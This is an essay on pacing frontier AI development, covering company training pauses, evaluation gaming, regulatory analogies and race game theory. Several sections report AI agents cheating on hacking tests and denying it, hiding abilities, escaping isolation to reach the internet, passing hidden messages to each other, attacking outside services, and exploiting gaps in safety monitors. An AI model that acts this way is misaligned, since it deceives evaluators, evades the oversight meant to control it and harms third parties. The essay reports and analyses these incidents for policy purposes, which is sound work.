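Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Instructions not to cheat help more but can also hide the problem. When Kouremetis threatened models with automatic failure and listed what they must not do, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stronger instructions, and cheating shifted from searching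 the web toward probing the test's infrastructure. Auditors who watched only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Evaluators have some good ways to prevent or detect misleading test results. To check whether a model is hiding an ability, the AI Futures Project suggests training it further on the relevant tasks, which should bring the ability out. It would also have AI auditors search a company's research records for signs that the company trained the model to underperform. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train on them. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of real use, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested.

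These replies work better against companies than against a very capable model that can tell when its behavior matters. They also make the control problem harder. A rule that depends on growth needs a consistent scale, but if evaluators replace their tests often enough to prevent gaming, this year's score may not be comparable with last year's. Evaluators would have to run old and new tests side by side for a while, as statisticians do when they revise a price index.

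### Whether risk estimates are too subjective

A company could reasonably object that no government should restrict its research because a few experts guessed the risk was 1.1% instead of 0.9%. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this objection. It worries that companies will press assessors to call their AI safe, and that a hostile government could use risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. Nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased, but a limit on computing applies equally to every frontier company, and bribery to get around it is easier to catch.

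It is also very hard to tell which assessors are right while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose one assessor thinks each company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Three companies then go 17 months, or 51 company-months, without a catastrophe. The first assessor's estimate implied a 60% chance of this outcome, and the second's implied 95%. That favors the second by only a factor of about 1.6, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

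Governments could score assessors on their forecasts of more frequent events, such as how many agents will break out of test environments in the next three months or what the next model will be able to do. This would expose assessors who are badly wrong about these events, but it wouldn't show that the others are right about extinction.

A rule that avoids explicit risk estimates, such as reserving 70% of computing for customers, still depends on somebody's view of how dangerous the remaining research is, and that view is harder to criticize if nobody has written it down. Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear power and aviation is helpful because those industries also have to make the case for safety before an accident happens. But AI companies lack those industries' decades of experience with parts that fail in familiar ways.

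The objection is weaker when a risk estimate is used to slow development than when it is used to permit going faster, because a mistake would then delay progress by some months rather than risk a catastrophe. The most defensible arrangement would be a speed limit for every frontier company that risk estimates could only tighten. Bank capital rules similarly set a minimum that applies even when a bank's own models produce a lower figure. To raise the limit, officials would need evidence that outsiders can check, such as safeguards that have survived long attacks or auditors' findings from inside the company.

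The AI Futures Project would introduce its proposals in roughly this order, starting with simple limits and moving to a risk ceiling once competent assessors exist. If the assessors are too pessimistic, the ceiling could delay useful work for a long time. A government could limit the delay by making each extra restriction expire after a few months unless the assessors renew it and publish a new explanation.

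## What happened when speed was actually limited

Before July 2026, no leading AI company had disclosed pausing training over safety concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced several pauses. Each company chose when to stop and restart, and most of its other work continued. Regulators in aviation, driverless cars and banking have used rules that look more like a speed limit, which have had longer to produce results.

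### OpenAI's break-in and first pause

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. It had tried to isolate the AI agents running on them, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages in an internal software library. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed some of this in late May. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the messages. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the library and resumed testing the models' hacking abilities. Agents were back on the internet by July 8, the day of the rebuild.

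In the tests, agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve an answer. Many looked for the answers elsewhere, which led them to attack Hugging Face and an application on the cloud platform Modal. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grader would also check how they got them. It didn't, so the attack never improved their scores.

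A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, almost ten weeks after the first message. If dangerous capability doubles every four months, it grows by nearly half in that time.

OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly and decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the company announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards.

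*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two-week pause to late July, so the July halt and the pause announced in August seem to be parts of one response. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on products continued, and that OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the break-in. The other reason OpenAI gave was Astra's suspected hacking abilities. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

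### The September pause

On September 20, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

This time the company published its conditions for restarting. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own systems to look for others. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days.

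Publishing the conditions was a clear improvement on the summer, when OpenAI described the pause only after it had ended. But OpenAI still decided for itself whether it had met them. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, since each new level of capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power don't have.

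### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. Both statements could be true if Anthropic considered its pause too narrow to count as slowing down, but outsiders had no way to know about the pause until the company disclosed it.

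Anthropic's pause had a trigger similar to OpenAI's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three organizations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

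No such incident prompted Anthropic's training delay in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic hasn't published a test for meeting that standard, so the delay will end when the company is satisfied.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and adopted its 14-day waiting period. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. According to Constantin, more than 100 others were moving at the end of November, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These transfers could slow capabilities research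 more than the six-week delay does, since they have no announced end date. They also put more people on safety work during the extra time, which a delay alone doesn't guarantee.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Grounds for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Break-in at Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Research jobs that ran code or used the internet; reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; varied for other jobs | Stronger isolation and monitoring, judged job by job |
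| Anthropic, summer | Claude's access to real systems during tests | Hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Stronger containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Agent reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed; further attacks on its own systems |
| Anthropic, November (training) | None; a higher standard | First stage of training for the next generation | At least six weeks | Company satisfied with security and alignment |
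| Anthropic, November (release) | Inadequate safeguards against misuse | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Better misuse classifiers |

### What changed in safety

The companies found and fixed many weaknesses. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defense during the tests that went wrong. It built a system that scans a model's actions as they happen and blocks apparent attempts to escape, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. By late November, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

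OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. The new rule addresses a failure in the spring, when tests kept running after a team saw warning signs.

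The evidence that these changes made models safer is mixed. OpenAI's July rebuild failed within a day, and its August safeguards didn't prevent the September escape. But the September escape was much smaller. OpenAI reported one agent sending queries to a chatbot, whereas the July attack involved hundreds of agents and went on for days. Kahn writes that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, and that until September it had reported none from after July 20. The lack of later reports could be a sign of progress, or OpenAI may not have found later incidents yet. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

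Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg.

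It isn't clear how much of this work needed a pause. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, months before it stopped any training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But OpenAI would have taken an obvious risk if it had kept training its most capable agents in September with a known hole in its network. A pause is easiest to justify when a company has a specific flaw to fix that is dangerous only while training runs.

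### Whether the frontier slowed

Capability scores and release dates show no sign of a slowdown so far, but the pauses were too short to show up clearly in the scores. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Even if a company made no progress while it paused, it would fall behind this trend by only about 0.4 points in 11 days, 0.5 points in two weeks and 1.6 points in six weeks. Gaps this small would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between one model and the next.

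OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, and by October Epoch AI had tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June and had released Fable 5.1 by October and Mythos 5.2 by November 9. But these models had probably completed much of their training before the pauses, so any delay might show up only in their successors. Anthropic's November delay can't affect a release until 2027.

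METR still found rapid acceleration at Anthropic in October, after the company's summer pause. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra mostly moved computing to other models.

Monitoring may slow OpenAI more than its pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI would do about 17% less of that work, the equivalent of losing two months a year. The two-week and 11-day pauses total less than one month. But OpenAI can buy more chips, and much of its research doesn't need this monitoring, so the effect on the company as a whole is smaller.

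None of the pauses committed rivals to anything. Anthropic continued most of its training during OpenAI's summer pause. On November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced its delay the next day. Amodei thinks six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks may be substantial for Anthropic's position, but the world gains much less than six weeks if a rival is about to reach the same capability.

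### The limits of voluntary examples

The pauses are good evidence that a leading AI company can stop its most important training and start it again. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt that any company would do this during a race. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay, but one day's share price is a poor guide to how investors would react to a year-long delay.

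We still don't know what a longer or stricter limit would cost, because companies choose pauses they can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic could exempt valuable work, keep selling their existing models and restart when waiting became too expensive. Studying only these cases would probably lead us to underestimate the cost of a government-imposed limit. We might also underestimate its benefits, since a two-week pause leaves no time for slow research.

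Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when they disclosed their summer pauses, which gave them a reason to look careful. Their safety concerns may still have been real, but the planned share sales make it harder to predict what the companies would do with less public attention. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

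There is no comparison group, and each company introduced new monitoring, stronger isolation and other changes around the time it paused, so nobody can say what the pause achieved by itself. A more informative trial would announce the limit and the conditions for lifting it in advance, apply them to several companies and let outsiders check the results. The limit on Boeing's production came closer to this, though it applied to only one company.

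### A monthly cap on Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Later that month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the company from making more than 38 MAX planes a month until the agency was satisfied with Boeing's quality control.

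The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan. It then tracked six measures, including how many hours workers spent redoing faulty work, how often suppliers' parts ran short and how proficient employees were. With these measures, the FAA could spot trouble in the factory before another plane failed in the air. It also put more inspectors in the factories.

The cap had little direct effect at first because Boeing couldn't make 38 planes a month. It slowed its production lines to fix defects, and a strike then stopped them for almost two months. Deliveries of all 737s fell from 396 in 2023 to 265 in 2024, an average of 22 a month. Boeing reached the cap in mid-2025. After inspecting the production lines, the FAA raised the cap by about 11%, to 42 a month, in October 2025, 21 months after imposing it. Boeing said it would seek later increases in steps of five planes, at least six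 months apart.

The cap on Boeing's production is about as close as any industry has come to the adjustable limit that supporters of pacing want. It kept a dangerous product line running, allowed increases only with evidence of better quality, and was raised slightly. But nobody can separate the cap's effect from that of the additional inspectors, new managers and pressure from airlines. Boeing produced below the cap for more than a year, so the cap probably mattered most by preventing the company from rushing back to a higher rate.

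The cap was enforceable because planes are easy to count. Each one needs a certificate before an airline can fly it, and when the cap began, the FAA was issuing the certificates for new MAX planes, so Boeing couldn't secretly build and sell extra ones. AI regulators could count large training runs or public releases, but these differ from one another much more than MAX planes do. One new AI model may be slightly better than the last, while another may be able to automate research. Each model can also help build the next, so a constant number of models a year wouldn't mean constant progress.

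Boeing's customers also couldn't easily switch to its main rival, Airbus. The cap didn't apply to Airbus, but Airbus had already sold years' worth of its competing planes and struggled to make more. Its deliveries rose only from 735 in 2023 to 766 in 2024. In AI, a customer can often switch to another company's model the same day, so a cap on a single developer would move business to its rivals much faster than the FAA's cap did.

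### Half the fleet at Cruise

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let the driverless taxi companies Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The next day, the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

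On October 2, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its owner, General Motors, ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

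Halving the fleet reduced how often the cars met a dangerous situation, but it didn't change what they would do in one. Every car ran essentially the same software, so they would all have the same flaws. Suppose the full fleet would have averaged one serious crash in the 45 days between the DMV's request and October 2. The chance of at least one crash in that time would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. With half as many cars, it would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but it still leaves a high chance of a serious crash if the software has a serious flaw.

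The DMV also depended on Cruise for information. It accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. An outside law firm later found that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff hadn't told them what the video showed. In 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators.

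A limit needs more than units that are easy to count. Cruise's cars were as easy to count as Boeing's planes, but the DMV published no measurable standard that Cruise had to meet to win back the rest of its fleet, and it had no independent view of how the cars behaved. Two agencies had also made opposing decisions about Cruise within eight days. AI raises similar problems. Copies of a model share its flaws, and in July 2026 outsiders learned what OpenAI's agents had done largely from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators would help provide independent information. Limiting the number of agents a company runs would reduce exposure, as limiting the number of cars did at Cruise, but a single copy of a very capable model might cause a catastrophe.

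The rule allowed for differences between companies. Waymo needed the same permits but didn't have to cut its fleet, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. An AI limit based on each company's own safety record could slow a careless company without slowing the whole industry. This would help only if the careful companies' models were actually safe, since those companies would keep advancing the frontier at their own speed.

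### A formula for bank capital

The countercyclical capital buffer is a formula for tightening a limit as danger rises. Banks must keep capital, mostly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed that banks build up extra capital during credit booms and use it in busts.

The formula depends on the credit gap. Officials divide a country's total private debt by its GDP, then subtract the long-term trend in that ratio. If the gap is g percentage points, the recommended buffer, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, is

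2.5 × (g − 2) / 8

for gaps between 2 and 10 points. Below 2 points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. For example, a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. Officials usually give banks up to a year to reach a higher buffer but can lower it immediately.

As with other proportional rules, a small error in the credit gap changes the buffer only slightly, but the errors are sometimes large. Two Federal Reserve economists, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, found in 2011 that later revisions to the US credit gap were as large as the gap itself. The revisions came mostly from the estimated trend rather than the data on debt and GDP, because officials can't tell whether the latest rise in debt is a temporary boom or part of a new trend until several more years have passed. If the true gap is 6 points, an error of 4 points in either direction changes the recommended buffer from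 1.25% to zero or to the full 2.5%.

The trend can also stay too high for years after a boom ends. In 2017, the formula gave a buffer of zero for the UK because debt was still below its trend, which the boom before 2008 had inflated. Bank of England officials thought risks had returned to normal and raised the buffer to 1% anyway. The Basel Committee had told officials to use their judgment as well as the formula.

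But officials who rely on judgment can also choose to do nothing. The Federal Reserve kept its countercyclical capital buffer at zero throughout the late 2010s, and many European countries did the same or set a very low one. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, and the UK cut its buffer from 1% to zero, which the Bank of England said could support up to £190 billion of lending. Across the euro area, though, the buffers came to only about 0.1% of banks' risk-weighted assets, so there was very little to release. Many countries have since decided to require a buffer even when risks look normal, so that having one doesn't depend on recognizing a boom in time.

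A formula for AI would have the same trouble with trends, and probably worse. Banking officials can compare decades of data from many countries, whereas the current trend in Epoch AI's index began only in September 2024, and estimates of software progress range from 2x to 50x a year. If the index jumped five points, officials would have to decide whether the cause was one unusually good model or the start of runaway AI research. A permanent limit that doesn't depend on detecting the change would be safer, as banking officials concluded about their buffer.

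An AI limit would also need the opposite timing from bank buffers. Officials give banks time to build their buffers because a sudden increase could cut off lending, and they release the buffers quickly because banks need the money in a crisis. An AI limit would have to tighten within days or weeks, before capabilities rose much further, and loosen only after a careful review.

If a country raises its buffer, banks from other countries that follow the Basel rules have to apply it to their loans there, up to 2.5%. A borrower can't avoid the rule by going to one of these banks, although it may be able to borrow from a lender that isn't a bank. AI regulators would like a similar agreement, but none exists. A country could apply its rules to every model sold within its borders, but that would only limit sales there. A foreign developer could still train a more powerful model at home and use it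 to build the next one.

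## How competition undoes a slowdown

When one company slows down, only that company loses progress, but its rivals also benefit from the lower risk of disaster. The leading companies can therefore all want a slower race and still keep racing. Countries have the same problem, and they have fewer ways to check on each other.

### Why two companies race

Suppose two companies are competing to build a very powerful AI system, and winning is worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one of them races, it has a 90% chance. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. The expected payoffs, with company A's first, are:

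| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| A races | 63, 7 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A expects 63 rather than 45 if B goes slowly, and 30 rather than 7 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and expect 30 each, although they could have expected 45 each if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

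In a real disaster, each company would probably lose more than the prize. Suppose it loses an additional D. Racing against a slow rival adds 18 to a company's payoff but raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if D is below 90. Racing against a rival that is also racing adds 23 and raises the chance by 10 points, so it is worthwhile if D is below 230. If D is between 90 and 230, each company wants to do whatever the other does, so both will go slowly if they trust each other and race if they don't. If D is above 230, both will go slowly even without trust.

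Fear can therefore end a race, but only if each company thinks its own restraint lowers the risk. If one company racing were just as dangerous as two, the second would not hold back at any value of D. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone. The players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

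Others are more hopeful. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a doubtful policy even for a country that cares only about its own interests. Each side in the example above could race or hold back, depending on how bad it thinks a disaster would be and how much its own restraint would help.

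### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known model of how an AI race affects safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each of n competitors has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The safety level is the probability that the competitor's AI won't cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so each competitor's score is

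c − s

and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If μ is large, the most capable company usually wins, but if μ is small, a weaker company can win by taking more risks.

The model also includes enmity between companies, e. A company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. When e is 1, a company considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

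Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own, and every capability from 0 to μ is equally likely. All the companies choose the same safety level, s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one company lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, so it gains d × e × s/μ. But when it does win, which happens 1/n of the time, its AI is slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses d/n. The gain and the loss balance when

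s = μ/(n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, companies choose complete safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two companies would choose complete safety, while five would choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster. A company with more rivals is less likely to win, so it loses less by making a victory more dangerous.

The effect of information is more surprising. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the second company divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second company would do better by cutting its own safety and winning. When the race is close, the leader can therefore afford almost no safety. The chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1 are:

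| Companies | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk ranking of the last two columns can reverse. With two companies, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each company knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both capabilities.

This complicates the case for more openness, because public capability scores let companies see how close the race is. But the model doesn't include agreements between companies. Companies that have agreed to go slowly need to know whether their rivals are complying, and an auditor could report that without revealing how capable anyone's AI systems are.

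Hostile language also appears dangerous under the model, because a company that describes a rival's victory as a catastrophe is making a case for taking more risks itself. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader can maintain twice as much safety with the same lead.

The model has obvious gaps because companies choose their safety levels once, can't respond to each other, and never win customers through safety. Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" relies on the possibilities the model leaves out. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

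### Small limits and small breaches

Competition affects a speed limit differently from a halt because violations of a limit are harder to identify. Any frontier training run violates a halt, but auditors enforcing a limit have to distinguish permitted research from slightly more of the same research.

Suppose an audit estimates a company's research computing with a standard error of 10%, and auditors accuse the company only if the estimate is at least 20% over the limit. If the company exceeds the limit by 10%, each audit has only a 16% chance of catching it. Averaging 12 monthly estimates would reduce the standard error to about 3%, so auditors could use a much smaller margin and catch the company more than 90% of the time. But this works only if the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the company hid the same chips every month.

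Small breaches also add up. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race as a fixed number of steps, which developers complete faster if they ignore safety. A company that secretly went 10% faster than an agreed limit would take 20 months to do what its honest rivals did in 22.

On the other hand, an honest company has less to lose under a speed limit. If v is the permitted speed as a share of normal speed, and a rival cheats at full speed for t months before anyone notices, the honest company falls behind by

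(1 − v) × t

If a rival cheats undetected for four months, a company that complies falls behind by four months of progress under a halt, two months under a half-speed limit and about 12 days under a limit of 90% of full speed. A company might risk the smaller loss but not the larger one. However, if cheating on the half-speed limit takes eight months to detect instead of four, the company falls behind by four months, as it would under the halt.

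Companies could reduce the risk further by slowing down in turns. For example, one company could delay its next model by two weeks and add another two weeks only if its rivals match the first delay. After six rounds, every company would have waited 12 weeks, and none would ever have waited more than two weeks longer than its rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks something similar could happen with risk ceilings. If companies trusted the same outside assessments, they could lower their risk gradually, although any one of them could restart the race.

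Anthropic's delay to its next training run in November 2026 could be the first move in such an exchange. Rivals would lose little progress by matching it. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

This kind of exchange works only if the companies expect it to continue. Suppose the two companies in the payoff table face the same choice every year, and after one breach both race forever. A company will keep its promise only if it values a payoff next year at least 55% as much as the same payoff this year. If it thinks there is an even chance that somebody will win the race this year, it has little reason to keep its promise for the sake of later cooperation. An agreement between companies could therefore fail just as AI becomes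 most dangerous.

### Amodei's three-step plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a way for companies to slow down together. In the first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. In the third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen in order, and Anthropic committed to the first one immediately.

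The plan partly addresses Anthropic's reasons for not stopping alone. Commenting on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes cites Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider deliberation that is missing. A lack of coordination had already led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right."

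Altman matched a promise to let outsiders into his company, which does little to slow progress. Nobody agreed to a pace of development that day. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists commercial rivalry, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. OpenAI said it would delay going public that year while it continued its safety work, which temporarily removes one source of pressure.

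### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to restrict competition can break US antitrust law, and an agreement to delay new products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. A company can decide on its own to slow down and announce that decision, but it risks a lawsuit if it agrees with its rivals on how long to delay.

Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety with each other. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Constantin points out that nobody could grant such a waiver in Europe, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only soft protection for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

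In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The danger is real, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use the meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. An exemption for sharing security flaws and test methods would be much less risky than one for agreeing on release dates, but it would also do much less to slow companies down.

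A law could also set a common speed, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on one. Alternatively, section 708 of the US Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to slow AI research.

### Whether the leader gains from a slowdown

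Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei also wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so competitors would have to change more than Anthropic would.

The leading company can gain from a slowdown. Suppose its best model normally stays ahead for two months before a rival releases a better one. If every company develops models at half speed, that model stays ahead for four months, and the company has twice as long to profit from it. Paying for outside evaluators and strong security is also harder for a small company than for a large one.

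Other designs put the leader at a disadvantage. If an equal ceiling on computing holds the leader to half speed while a rival six months behind still goes at full speed, the leader loses its lead in a year. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, losing its lead would also make the leader less safe, because it can take only the precautions its lead allows. A ceiling on the leaders could turn a comfortable lead into a close race among many companies, which is the most dangerous case in the model.

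So whether Anthropic would benefit depends on the details of the limit, and Karpf has good reason to oppose Anthropic writing them. But his objection is to who sets the limit, and it doesn't show that a limit would be harmful.

### How much the US can slow down alone

American companies often object that China would overtake them if they slowed down. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. It therefore expects an American lead of four to eight months to last about a year if the US stopped.

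A simple calculation shows how long a US slowdown could last before China caught up. Suppose China is six months behind, moves at the same speed as the US, and would need 12 months to cover that distance without American help. Its own work then accounts for half its current speed, and following the US accounts for the other half. Suppose this second half shrinks in proportion when the US slows down. If the US went at half speed, China would go at 75% of its current speed. It would gain a quarter of a month every month and catch up in 24 months, during which the US would have made 12 months' worth of progress at its current speed.

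The US can therefore delay its own progress by about 12 months in total before China catches up, whether it stops for one year, goes at half speed for two, or goes at 90% of normal speed for ten. A gentler limit doesn't increase the total, but it lets the government choose when to use the delay, and most of the benefit would come from saving it for the critical window. The AI Futures Project also concludes that slowing down alone could gain at most a year or so.

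The estimate of one year is uncertain. Scher and colleagues put the figure at about six months. If that is right, a US government that planned on 12 months would fall behind before the slowdown ended. The government would need good information about secret Chinese research to know when to speed up again. Speeding up could itself be dangerous, since American companies would be rushing through the most advanced stage of development with a rival close behind.

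*America First* raises the possibility that the US could set the pace alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. That would work only while the US stays ahead, and slowing down uses up its lead. What American companies publish during a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project wants them to publish most of their safety research, but thinks full openness about algorithms makes more sense as part of an international deal than as something the US does alone.

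### Security and the Chinese lead

American companies' real lead may be smaller than their lead in capability scores, because their security isn't good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Suppose the US is six months ahead of China, but China can steal each new model a month after it is finished. The real lead is then one month, however fast American companies go. If they slowed down by three months and used the time to stop the theft, they would still be about three months ahead, and possibly more if China depended on what it stole. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing AI research while rapidly improving security.

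This argument is persuasive for a delay that companies actually use to improve security. It doesn't support a long delay, because even a secure company loses ground every month it moves more slowly than its rivals.

Anthropic has a more cautious view of the competition. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, the company argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they lead now mainly because they have more computing power. Amodei therefore supports both talks with China and continued export controls. In his November essay, he still insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

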